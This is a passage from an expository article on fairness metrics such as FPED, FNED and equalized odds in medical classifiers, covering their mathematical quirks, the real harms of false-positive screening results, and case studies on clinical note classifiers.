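|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 500 | 15% | 75 | 0.0875 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.25% | 625 | FPED = 0.1375 |

Group 1 has 64% of the false positives but accounts for 9% of FPED, while group 3 accounts for 64% of FPED with 12% of the false positives. The FPR gap used in the equalized odds difference is 0.10. FPED is larger by 0.0375, which is the distance between group 2's FPR and the overall FPR.

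Now swap the sizes of groups 1 and 3 and keep every group's FPR the same. The 5% rate applies to 500 people, and the 15% rate to 8,000:

| Group | Healthy patients | FPR | False positives | Distance from overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 0.0875 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 15% | 1,200 | 0.0125 |
| All | 10,000 | 13.75% | 1,375 | FPED = 0.1375 |

False positives more than double, from 625 to 1,375, which brings the overall rate to 13.75%, but FPED doesn't change. A small minority has three times the majority's false positive rate in the first population and a third of it in the second. A hospital would respond to these situations differently, but the sum is the same because it doesn't depend on whether a small group is above or below the overall rate, or on how many people the classifier wrongly flags.

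Unlike the equalized odds difference, FPED can also change when each group's error rates stay the same. If the three groups were the same size, with FPRs still at 5%, 10% and 15%, the overall FPR would be 10%, group 2 would add nothing, and FPED would be 0.10. So a classifier with the same three FPRs at two hospitals could have an FPED of 0.1375 at one and 0.10 at the other only because the hospitals serve different mixes of patients.

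A worse classifier can have a lower FPED. If group 1's FPR in the first population rises from 5% to 10%, the classifier wrongly flags 400 more people, and nobody benefits. But the overall rate rises to 10.25%, closer to the rates of the other two groups, and FPED falls from 0.1375 to 0.0525. A useless classifier can also get a perfect score, as it can with equalized odds. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) points out that FPED and FNED are both zero for a model that gives the same answer for every input.

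### Dividing by the number of groups

If the hospital in the first table recorded group 3 as two groups of 250 people, each with an FPR of 15%, the distance of 0.0875 would count twice. FPED would rise from 0.1375 to 0.225, even though no patient's result had changed. The equalized odds difference would stay the same because the split adds no new rate.

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) criticized FPED and FNED for depending on how many groups a study considers. It argued that this makes results incomparable across studies and can make them look misleadingly high. The problem was common because many papers relied on these two measures alone.

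*Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) applied the same kind of sum to accuracy and several other measures. For Clinical BERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, the summed differences in accuracy were 37.83 percentage points by age, 12.14 by race and 1.91 by gender. The paper concluded that the model was relatively fair to men and women. The gender figure is just the gap in accuracy between two groups, while the age figure is a total that grows with the number of age bands, so the model isn't necessarily twenty times as uneven by age as by gender.

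The upper limit on the sum also applies to accuracy. Even with ten age bands, the largest accuracy gap between two of them would be at least 37.83 ÷ 9, or 4.2 points. That is more than twice the gender gap, so the paper's ranking holds, although its figures make the contrast look larger than it is.

The obvious remedy is to divide by the number of groups, which turns the total into an average distance. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) did this with FNED in *Behind the Mask*. They tested programs that find and mask people's names in text, which hospitals also need to do when they prepare patient records for research. In one comparison, Google's program missed 51.2% of names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people, 18.6% of names associated with white people, and 28.6% overall. The two groups' distances from the overall rate, 22.6 and 10.0 points, add up to 32.6, which is the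 gap between the groups, as it must be when there are only two. Dividing by two gives the published figure of 16.3, which a reader could easily mistake for that gap.

With many groups, averaging can make a serious disparity look trivial. In the first three-group population, the average distance is 0.046. Adding seven groups whose FPR equals the overall 6.25% leaves FPED at 0.1375 but lowers the average to 0.014, though group 3's patients are no better off. Czarnowska and colleagues saw this dilution in their experiments and urged researchers to report the result for each group whenever possible. Averaging also doesn't entirely remove the effect of splitting a group. Splitting group 3 into two identical groups raises the average from 0.046 to 0.056.

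Another option is to weight each distance by the group's share of the healthy patients. The sum would then be 0.02 in the example, and splitting a group into identical parts would not change it. But group 3 would contribute only 22% of the total despite having by far the highest FPR, so a developer could nearly ignore it. Any choice of weights requires deciding whether a disparity should count for more when it affects more people.

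### Adding FPED and FNED together

Some researchers combine the two sums into a single "total bias". *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare ways of training language models to avoid stereotypes. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) uses it for fake news detectors, with subject areas in place of demographic groups, but also reports FPED, FNED and accuracy separately.

In medicine, adding FPED and FNED combines differences in false alarms with differences in missed disease. A total of 0.14 might consist of 0.12 from FPED and 0.02 from FNED, which would mean that some groups get many more needless follow-up tests than others. If the two values were swapped, some groups would have many more undetected illnesses than others. The total gives a percentage point of either error rate the same weight, although the two represent different numbers of people. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100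 are ill, a percentage point of the FPR is nine healthy patients, and a percentage point of the FNR is one ill patient.

The two sums can also lead to opposite conclusions. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. FNED showed a marked problem with sentences that mentioned cisgender people and FPED showed none, because the model misclassified positive sentences about this group but not negative ones. A combined total would have been high without showing which kind of error caused it.

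Total bias also doesn't measure accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained the same language model by several methods and tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One version had a total bias of 5.6 and answered 50.4% of the questions correctly, while another had a slightly worse total bias of 5.8 but answered 86.8% correctly.

### What each group is compared with

Measuring each group's distance from the overall rate is only one possible design. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and sorted 22 existing measures into three families. Some compare each group with a background, some compare pairs of groups, and some compare all the groups at once. FPED belongs to the background family. The FPR part of the equalized odds difference compares all the groups at once. The three approaches give different answers for the first three-group population:

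| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each group with everyone | 0.0125 + 0.0375 + 0.0875 | 0.1375 |
| Average over pairs of groups | (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 3 | 0.067 |
| All groups at once | 0.15 − 0.05 | 0.10 |

Only the first result depends on the sizes of the groups.

Instead of the whole population, the background can be everyone outside the group being measured, so that a large group isn't compared with itself. In the example, this raises group 1's distance from 0.0125 to 0.0625, its share of the sum from 9% to 31%, and the total to 0.199. The background can also be a privileged group, with only the other groups measured against it. If group 1 is the background, the sum is 0.05 + 0.10, or 0.15, regardless of group sizes. This is the natural choice if the question is whether disadvantaged patients get more false alarms than privileged ones, but somebody has to decide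 in advance which group is privileged.

All these versions discard the sign of each difference. Czarnowska and colleagues ran experiments with 15 measures, only two of which kept the sign, and recommended using at least one that does. For FPED, the simplest way to keep the sign is to report the signed differences without adding them, since they would partly cancel in a sum, as the two gaps do in the average odds difference. In the first population, the signed differences are −1.25, +3.75 and +8.75 percentage points for groups 1, 2 and 3. After the swap, they are −8.75, −3.75 and +1.25. The two populations have the same FPED, but the signed differences show that group 3 gets more false alarms than average in both and that group 1 has an unusually low rate in the second.

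### Measures that need no threshold

FPED describes a classifier at one threshold, and another threshold may give a very different result. Researchers who want a measure of the scores themselves have sometimes applied the same sum to the AUC. This doesn't work well, because the overall AUC also covers pairs in which the ill patient belongs to one group and the healthy patient to another, so it is not an average of the group AUCs.

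Dixon and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented toxicity classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short" and scores comments with "tall" and "average" normally. Within each of the three groups, it separates toxic from harmless comments with an AUC of 0.93. For all comments together, the AUC is only 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments score higher than toxic comments from the other groups. The summed AUC difference is therefore three times 0.14, or 0.42, although the three group AUCs are identical.

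The researchers instead proposed a "pinned" AUC, calculated after mixing each group's comments with an equally large sample of all comments. It was 0.84 for "tall", 0.84 for "average" and 0.79 for "short", so the lowest value was correctly that of the group with inflated scores. But they then summed each group's distance from the overall AUC of 0.79, as in FPED. In this example the sum is 0.10, with 0.05 each from "tall" and "average", which the classifier treats normally, and zero from "short", which it mistreats.

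In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues replaced the pinned AUC, partly because it was sensitive to differences between groups in the share of toxic comments. The medical equivalent is a difference in prevalence, which is common. They proposed five measures to be read together, including the AUC within the group. The "background positive, subgroup negative" AUC is the most relevant of the other four to false positives. In medical terms, it is the probability that an ill patient outside the group scores higher than a healthy patient in it. When it is low, many healthy patients in the group score higher than ill patients outside it, so a single threshold for everyone will produce either false positives in the group or missed cases outside it.

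Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of a public toxicity classifier. For sentences with the word "homosexual", this measure was 0.43 in the first version, which is worse than guessing, and 0.91 in a later version whose developers had tried to reduce the bias. The ordinary AUC within that group was already 0.98 in the first version, so it did not reveal the problem.

The negative average equality gap, another of the five measures, compares harmless comments with other harmless comments, or healthy patients with other healthy patients. It is the probability that one from the group scores higher than one from outside it, minus one half. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means the group tends to score higher. For "homosexual" it fell only from 0.50 in the first version to 0.45 in the later one, so harmless sentences with the word still outscored other harmless sentences about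 95% of the time. By the other measure the developers had mostly fixed the problem, because these sentences now scored below most toxic ones, but they still scored well above other harmless sentences. This would make little difference at a high threshold, but at a low one the classifier would still flag many more harmless sentences about gay people than about others.

That dependence on the threshold is the main limitation of these measures for a hospital. Borkan and colleagues proved that if the average gap is zero, the groups have equal rates at some threshold, but that threshold may not be the one in use. They also gave an example in which one group's scores have the same averages as everyone else's but are more spread out, and none of their five measures detected the difference. A medical classifier with such scores and a high threshold could flag more healthy patients in that group.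 Threshold-free measures are useful to a developer who hasn't yet chosen a threshold. When a product has a fixed threshold and hidden scores, as the retinal program DAIRET does, patients are affected by the FPR at that threshold, and nobody outside the company can calculate the threshold-free measures.

A more recent proposal from medicine is the group-level AUC, which Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. It takes every pair of one ill and one healthy patient in which at least one belongs to the group, and measures how often the ill patient has the higher score. This compares the group with the whole population. For three groups it produces three numbers, whereas a separate AUC for each combination of the ill patient's group and the healthy patient's group would produce nine.

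They applied it to PREVENT, an equation that estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related disease, using the records of 166,088 Americans. The ordinary AUC was almost the same for Hispanic patients (0.781) and non-Hispanic patients (0.777). The group-level AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients, which suggests that the equation ranks Hispanic patients poorly against the rest of the population.

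But the researchers also calculated a version that accounts for how soon each person became ill, and the difference reversed, with Hispanic patients scoring 0.841 and non-Hispanic patients 0.775. The results for Asian patients also reversed: they had the lowest group-level AUC of the three racial groups compared (0.710) but the highest value on the time-based version (0.840). When a fairness result changes with the definition of the outcome, it is hard to act on without an explanation for the reversal.

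The group-level AUC also gives little information about false positives in particular, because it pools two kinds of misranking. A healthy member of the group can score higher than an ill person outside it, which tends to cause false alarms in the group, or an ill member can score lower than a healthy person outside it, which tends to cause missed cases. The 2019 measures for toxic comments separate the two. Wang, Hong and colleagues cautioned that their measure shouldn't replace a detailed analysis of each group's errors, and that its estimates are very uncertain for small groups.

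## What a false positive costs a patient, and why it costs some more

Equalized odds and false positive equality difference count all false positives alike, whether one leads to a second blood test or to lung surgery. Researchers who use the FPR as a fairness measure in healthcare often cite Rajkomar and colleagues' *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018) on the harm of false positives. Rajkomar and colleagues discuss this harm in one sentence, without giving figures or citing a study. They argue that a higher FPR in a disadvantaged group might be especially damaging because it can lead to harmful interventions, such as unnecessary biopsies, and they give this as a reason to want equal specificity, which means equal FPRs.

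The authors also did not recommend equal FPRs for every classifier. They preferred equal TPRs where the main danger is that ill patients go unnoticed, and equal positive predictive values where clinicians might learn that alerts for one group are usually wrong and stop acting on them. They considered equal outcomes more important than any of these measures, and warned that equal error rates may not produce equal outcomes. The consequences of a false positive help explain why.

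### Follow-up tests and procedures

The next step for a flagged patient is usually another test. *Rates of Downstream Procedures and Complications Associated With Lung Cancer Screening* (Rendle, Saia and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 9,266 people who had a first CT scan for lung cancer at five American health systems. The scan looked abnormal in 1,472 of them, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 140 of those within a year. The other 1,332 had false positives. Of everyone screened, 32% had further imaging and 2.8% had an invasive procedure.

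False positives lead to invasive procedures more often for some diseases than for others. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US*, a 2025 modeling study, estimated yearly totals for three kinds of cancer screening. For lung cancer, the study assumed that the country offers screening by age and that 14.4% of people accept.

| Screening for | False positives | Invasive procedures | Procedures per 100 false positives |
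|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 3.3 million | 260,000 | 8 |
| Breast cancer | 3.3 million | 33,000 | 1 |
| Colorectal cancer | 2.1 million | 420,000 | 20 |

Lung and breast screening produce the same number of false positives in this model, but the lung ones are about eight times as likely to lead to an invasive procedure. The colorectal procedures are removals of polyps, so these patients receive a treatment as well as a test. (It isn't always a wasted one, since some polyps would later have become cancerous.)

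Serious complications are rare among people with false positives because most never have an invasive procedure. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT screening, 0.06% of false-positive scans led to a major complication after an invasive procedure, according to *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening*. The risk is much higher for those who do have a procedure. Rendle and colleagues found that 20.6% of patients who had one after an abnormal scan suffered a major complication, compared with 9.4% in the trial. Both figures include patients who had cancer and may have needed bigger operations, so the rate for false positives alone could be lower.

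About 26,000 people in the trial were assigned to CT scans, and 16 of them died within 60 days of an invasive diagnostic procedure. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* reports that six of the 16 did not have lung cancer, but cautions that some deaths soon after a procedure may be coincidences.

### Distress

Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, recruited 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms, of whom 272 turned out to have false positives and 174 had breast cancer. For comparison, they also recruited 864 women with normal results from the same clinics on the same days. The women answered a questionnaire on 12 psychological and social effects up to five times over three years. It included an anxiety scale from 0 to 18. The table shows how many points higher each group scored than women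 with normal results.

| Time | False positive | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final diagnosis | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| 1 month after | 2.39 | 5.35 |
| 6 months after | 1.08 | 3.68 |
| 18 months after | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 3 years after | 0.87 | 2.19 |

Before the diagnosis, the healthy women were about as anxious as the women with cancer, since nobody yet knew who was ill. Most of the extra anxiety disappeared within six months. After three years, women with false positives still scored worse than women with normal results on all 12 outcomes, but only four of the differences met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance (P < 0.01), and the difference in anxiety just missed it.

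Brodersen and Siersma's data don't establish their most striking conclusion, that six months after the diagnosis, a false positive had changed women's "existential values", such as their outlook on the future, as much as cancer had. On the study's 12-point scale for these values, the change relative to women with normal results was 1.74 points after a false positive and 2.90 after a cancer diagnosis. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show they were equal. The scale also counts changes for the better, so a woman who became more optimistic after a false positive would score as affected.

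Some of the distress may last much longer. In *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography*, Siersma, Brodersen and Gram (2023) followed 1,170 Danish women for 12 to 14 years. They found that women with false positives still reported more psychosocial consequences, though fewer than women who had had cancer.

Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) reported more reassuring results in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*. They interviewed 126 women in Norway who had received false positives, 18 months after screening. Of these, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, against 13% of women with normal results, and seven called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them. But most remembered it as one of many minor stresses, their quality of life was the same as that of the other women, and 98% would go to another screening. The 30 women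 who had biopsies fared worse physically, as eight had breast pain and ten had reduced sexual sensitivity.

The choice of questionnaire may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, the European studies that found lasting harm used a questionnaire written for false-positive mammograms, while an American study that found only a brief rise in anxiety used six general questions. A woman who sleeps badly before each mammogram might not score as anxious on general questions.

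### Labels and avoidance of care

A false positive can also leave a healthy person with a diagnosis. The best-known evidence of the effects comes from high blood pressure. It often has no symptoms, so a change in behavior after diagnosis is unlikely to come from the condition itself. *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (1978) followed men after screening at their workplace. Those labeled hypertensive took 5.2 more days off per year than before, an increase of 80%, while absence among employees in general rose by 9%. Among men who hadn't known they had high blood pressure, absence rose whether or not they started treatment, which suggests the drugs weren't responsible.

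This study provides limited evidence about false positives because its estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 2.3 days) and the men counted as truly hypertensive rather than as false positives. In a later study, Johnston, Gibson and colleagues found that hypertensive employees earned an average of 1,093 Canadian dollars less than matched colleagues in the fifth year after screening, although their incomes had been similar beforehand. But men who had already known about their condition also lost income, so the new label can't fully explain the loss.

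Pooled results don't support the finding about absence. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of screening for conditions other than cancer. In the four that measured absence from work or school, absence did not change significantly more for people who received a label than for people who didn't. Average anxiety rose to a clinically significant level immediately after a label, but returned to the normal range within about three months.

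Bloom and Monterossa (1981), in *Hypertension labeling and sense of well-being*, studied actual false positives. In a survey of 1,031 people in a low-income community, they found 71 whom a doctor had told they were hypertensive but whose blood pressure was normal on three measurements. None was taking medication for hypertension. These people reported more depressive symptoms and worse health than others with normal blood pressure. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't rule out that some of them felt unwell before the doctor labeled them. People who feel unwell see doctors more often and so have more chances to be mislabeled.

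Some patients avoid later tests after a false positive. Miglioretti (2024), in *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography*, describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million American mammograms. After a normal result, 77% of women returned for another screening within 30 months. After a false positive, 67% returned if they had been recommended a biopsy, and 61% if they had been told to come back in six months for another exam. Among women told to come back in six months after two screenings in a row, 56% returned. Cancer Health reports that 75% returned when they had needed only extra images within a few weeks. The delay and uncertainty may therefore discourage women from returning more than the false positive itself does.

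The effect of a false positive on whether women return for screening varies from place to place. *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 80.2% of 4,847 women in Bologna, Italy, came back after a false positive. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, cites population data in which a false positive reduced return by only about 3%, but the women who stayed away had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings.

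### How repeated tests add up

An FPR describes one test, but people are often screened many times. If a healthy person's results are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false positive in *n* tests is

$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^n$$

With an FPR of 10%, a healthy person who is tested ten times has a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of getting only correct results, and so a 65% chance of getting at least one false positive.

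American mammography is close to this example. HealthDay's *Likelihood of Return for Screening Low After False-Positive Mammogram* (2024) reports 345,343 false positives and 3,184,482 true negatives in Miglioretti's analysis, an FPR of 9.8%. Miglioretti puts the chance of at least one false positive over ten years of annual screening at 50% to 60%, and says that screening every two years nearly halves it. AJMC (2024) reports that one screening gives a false positive to 11% of American women and 2.5% of European women. At a rate of 2.5%, 22% of women would have a false positive over ten screenings. That is close to the 20% that *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results* cites for women who start at 50 and attend every two years.

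The formula gives somewhat higher figures than these studies because real results aren't independent. Dense breast tissue, for instance, makes a false positive more likely, and a woman who has it at one screening will probably have it at the next. In the extreme case, the same 10% of women would get a false positive at every screening and no one else would get any. The FPR would still be 10% at each screening, and women would still average one false positive over ten screenings. Comparing FPRs between groups can't show this concentration.

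Repeated testing can also widen a small gap between groups. Suppose the FPR is 2% in one group and 4% in another. If these are the only two groups, the false positive equality difference is 0.02, which looks negligible. After ten independent tests, however, 18% of the first group and 34% of the second have had at least one false positive. When rates are high, repeated testing narrows the gap instead. With FPRs of 30% and 40%, 97% of one group and 99% of the other have had a false positive after ten tests, so the average number per person, three versus four, is more informative than the share with at least one.

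Some classifiers repeat their predictions much more often than once a year. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If each score independently had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, 62% of patients without sepsis would have at least one within a day. Consecutive scores are usually very similar, so the real figure would be much lower. But a patient who stays in the hospital for two weeks still has more chances of a false alarm than one who goes home the next day.

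### Equal rates, unequal burdens

A simple product gives the expected harm from false positives for each healthy person in a group:

$$\text{burden} = \text{number of tests} \times \text{FPR} \times \text{harm per false positive}$$

Equalized odds requires the false positive rate to be the same in every group, but it doesn't account for how often patients are tested or how much each false positive harms them. Suppose two clinics use the same classifier for ten years and have the same false positive rate, but one tests patients every two years and the other every year. Healthy patients at the second clinic can expect twice as many false positives. If the two clinics' patients also have different insurance, they may pay different amounts for the follow-up to each one.

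| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in ten years | 5 | 10 |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| False positives per healthy patient | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patient's bill per false positive | $100 | $300 |
| Expected cost per healthy patient | $50 | $300 |

The FPR gap is zero, but false positives cost the second clinic's patients six times as much. To equalize the costs through the classifier alone, the second clinic would have to raise its threshold until its FPR fell to 1.7%, and it would then miss more disease. If the clinic instead tested every two years and its patients paid $100 per false positive, the costs would be equal at the original threshold. When most of the inequality comes from what happens after the flag, it makes more sense to change the follow-up than the classifier.

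The product treats a second false positive as being as harmful as the first. In Miglioretti's figures, however, one recommendation to come back in six months is associated with a drop in the return rate from 77% to 61%, and a second in a row with a further drop of only five percentage points. The product also requires a single unit of harm, and a $300 bill and a month of anxiety have no obvious common unit. It is most useful for finding which factor differs between groups.

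The number of tests can differ because of age, screening policy or a chronic illness that requires frequent monitoring. The false positive rate can differ because of where people go for care, even if each hospital treats all its patients alike. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* reports that the rate ranged from 3.8% to 69% across the sites of the National Lung Screening Trial. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* reports a rate of 58% among veterans in their first round of screening. If two racial groups mostly use different hospitals, a difference in the hospitals' rates becomes a difference between the groups.

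**The harm per false positive** is the hardest factor to measure. Part of it occurs before the all-clear, when Brodersen and Siersma found that anxiety was highest. In *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) found that patients from sparsely populated areas of Michigan were two to five times as likely as urban patients to wait a week for the report on a brain scan. If an AI system wrongly flags such a scan and the patient is told, a rural patient will probably worry for longer before a radiologist corrects the mistake. The extra harm may end with the all-clear. In *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) found no significant difference in subsequent distress between Danish women who got the all-clear on the day of their follow-up visit and women who waited longer,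 some of them over 120 days.

Miglioretti lists out-of-pocket expenses among the harms of false-positive mammograms, and the same bill is harder on a family without savings. A patient who can't afford the follow-up may skip it and never learn that the result was wrong.

Miglioretti also reports that Asian and Hispanic women were the least likely to return after a false positive. False positives may deter them more than they deter other women, or they may return less often after any result. Comparing how far each group's return rate falls between a normal result and a false positive would help distinguish these explanations. Rajkomar and colleagues suggested one reason the fall might be steeper in some groups. Patients whose communities medicine has exploited may already suspect that a model is biased against them, and avoid clinicians who use it. A false positive could confirm that suspicion.

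Harm also depends on whether anyone acts on the flag. In the United States, a positive drug test during pregnancy can lead a hospital to report the mother to child welfare authorities. If staff report Black mothers more readily than white mothers after the same result, a false positive is more dangerous for Black mothers even when the test has the same FPR for both groups. The same applies to a classifier that flags possible schizophrenia. A wrong diagnosis can lead to years of needless treatment with antipsychotic drugs, and Black patients will receive more of it if psychiatrists accept the flag more readily for them.

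Rajkomar and colleagues described how clinicians who get used to false alarms about one group may dismiss a correct alert about a member of that group. The product leaves out this harm because it falls on people who are ill. Neither the FPR nor the TPR measures it, because the classifier did flag the ill patient.

### When missed disease should come first

Many developers of medical AI consider a missed disease worse than a false alarm, so they compare only TPRs between groups. Lyu and colleagues did this for the same reason when they tested Prima, a model that looks for 52 diagnoses in brain MRI scans. They used 29,435 scans, taken over a year at the University of Michigan's health system. Prima's TPR did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it did for patients aged 34 to 61.

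For some of Prima's diagnoses, this priority is clearly right. A subdural hematoma, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull, can kill within hours. If the model only decides which scans a radiologist reads first, a false positive moves a healthy person's scan up the list, and the radiologist soon sees that nothing is wrong. This mainly harms the other patients in the queue, whose scans are read a little later.

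A false positive can also indicate a higher risk of later disease. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that, among almost half a million Swedish women, 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others. Some of the false positives may have been early cancers that the follow-up tests missed, and others may have reflected a real susceptibility. This gives women with a false positive a good reason to keep attending screening, but it doesn't justify a needless biopsy at the time.

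As a general rule, however, putting missed disease first overlooks the number of people affected. In Rendle and colleagues' data, the CT scans detected 92.7% of the lung cancers, which means they missed about 11. They produced 1,332 false positives, or about 120 for each missed cancer. So a missed cancer would have to be at least 120 times as bad as an average false positive for the missed cancers to do more harm in total. That is quite possible, since most of the false positives did not lead to an invasive procedure, but it needs an argument. (Net benefit, a measure that weights the two errors, makes this comparison explicit.)

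The same imbalance affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people in each of two groups, and 160 people in each have lung cancer. If the second group's TPR is five percentage points lower and its FPR is five points higher, the classifier misses eight more cancers in that group and gives 492 more healthy people a false positive. A study that compares only TPRs would not report the extra false positives.

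This omission is more serious when a model looks for many diagnoses at once. If a model checked for 52 conditions with an FPR of only 2% for each, and the errors were independent, 65% of healthy people would get at least one false diagnosis. Ten tests with an FPR of 10% would produce the same share. Errors on related diagnoses tend to occur together, so the real share would be lower, but checking TPRs alone would not reveal it.

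False positives can also cause missed disease when clinicians ignore alerts or patients stop coming. *Breast Cancer in Asia* reports that China discontinued an organized breast screening program because of high false-positive rates and a lack of money. So even a developer who cares only about finding disease has a reason to compare FPRs between groups.

It is reasonable to give avoiding missed disease priority over avoiding false positives when the illness is dangerous and treatable, delay makes it much worse, and a quick, harmless check can correct a false positive. Acute stroke meets these conditions if a specialist reviews the scan before anyone gives a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause bleeding. Diabetic eye screening meets them less well if the patient has to travel a long way and pay for the follow-up.

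Putting missed cases ahead of false positives is much harder to justify for mildly raised blood pressure, where a missed case can usually wait for the next visit and a wrong diagnosis may stay with someone for years. It is wrong for a drug test that can lead to an investigation of a family, unless a more accurate laboratory test is done before the investigation. Lung and breast cancer fall in between, because the disease can be fatal but healthy people go through repeated tests and some have biopsies. For these cancers, developers should compare both false positive and false negative rates between groups, and hospitals should also record what happened to people who were wrongly flagged.

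## What the measures have found in medical classifiers

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues calculated FPED, FNED and the equalized odds difference for classifiers that read hospital notes. False positives were about equally common in every racial group, but the classifiers missed many more diagnoses in some groups than in others. Researchers testing other medical AI, such as software that reads mammograms, have found clear gaps in the FPR between groups, though the groups that fare worse vary.

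### Diagnosis codes for hospital notes

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database with more than two million notes about patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. People had labeled the notes with codes from ICD-9, a standard list of medical conditions. The classifiers predicted which of the ten most common codes, such as those for high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, applied to each note. A false positive was a code that the classifier assigned but people had not, and a false negative was a code that people had assigned but the classifier missed.

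The researchers wanted to know whether hospitals could share synthetic notes instead of real ones. They trained a small language model on real notes and had it write new ones for patients with a given diagnosis, sex and race. They made a second set the same way but with differential privacy, which limits each note's influence on the model and adds random noise during training, so that it is hard to tell whether a particular note was in the training data. For a third set, they showed a larger medical language model a few real notes as examples instead of training one. They then trained one classifier on each synthetic set and one on real notes, and tested all four on about 7,500 real notes.

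| Training notes | F1 | FNED by race | FPED by race | Equalized odds difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Synthetic | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Synthetic, from examples only | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Synthetic, with differential privacy | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

(F1 is the average over the ten codes, and higher is better.)

FPED can't be smaller than the largest FPR gap between two groups, so the FPRs of any two racial groups were within about three percentage points of each other. The equalized odds difference of 0.20 to 0.30 must therefore be a gap in TPR. The share of correct codes that the classifier found differed between racial groups by up to 20 percentage points after training on real notes and up to 30 points after training on notes made with differential privacy.

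FNED is larger than the equalized odds difference in every row because it also counts the groups between the two extremes. Both measures were about 50% higher for the differentially private notes than for the real ones, so here they support the same conclusion.

The classifiers' error rates differed much less by sex. FPED was zero to two decimal places for all four. FNED was 0.02 for the ordinary synthetic notes and 0.04 for the other three sets, and the equalized odds difference matched FNED to within rounding. With two groups, FNED equals the TPR gap, and so does the equalized odds difference unless the FPR gap is larger.

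Ramesh and colleagues reused these results in 2025 to demonstrate their toolkit, SynthTextEval. They concluded that leaving out differential privacy gives fairer classifiers at a slightly higher risk to privacy. The privacy benefit was indeed modest. Of the identifying details in the real notes, 4.8% reappeared in the ordinary synthetic notes and 3.8% in the differentially private ones. (MIMIC-III had already replaced real names with placeholders, so the researchers counted placeholders.)

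The full table suggests that differential privacy itself may not have caused the wider gap. The classifier trained on notes written from examples, without differential privacy, had almost as large an equalized odds difference (0.29 versus 0.30). Across the four classifiers, the racial gap grew as F1 fell. Anything that makes the training notes worse may therefore widen the gap, although four classifiers are too few to establish this.

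More accurate classifiers don't always have smaller gaps between patient groups. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tested classifiers that look for sentences that describe a patient negatively, for example by implying that the patient is exaggerating pain. The most accurate classifier was trained on 3,543 labeled sentences and had an F1 of 0.93. The best language model given only 32 examples reached 0.90. But the classifiers trained on the full set had larger TPR and FPR gaps than the language models given few or no examples.

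### Why the gap was in missed codes

SynthTextEval justifies FPED by the harm of false positives, but the large disparity in its example was in false negatives. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for fairness.

One reason is that the FPR has less room to vary than the TPR. Most of the ten codes don't apply to a given note, so a classifier has many chances to be right by leaving a code out, which keeps its FPR low. Suppose 100 notes have three of the ten codes each, which makes 300 codes to find and 700 to leave out. A classifier that finds 195 of the 300 and wrongly adds 65 has a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 9%. If it made 50% more false positives in another group of the same size, that group's FPR would be 14%, about five points higher.

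A badly trained classifier may also assign few codes to anybody. With the differentially private notes, the F1 score that weights each code equally fell from 0.67 to 0.40, while the score that pools all the codes fell only from 0.70 to 0.54. This suggests that the classifier did worst on the less common of the ten codes. If it rarely assigned those codes, it would make few false positives with them in any group, and FPED would stay close to zero. This would not be evidence of fairness, because a classifier that never assigned any code would also have an FPED of zero.

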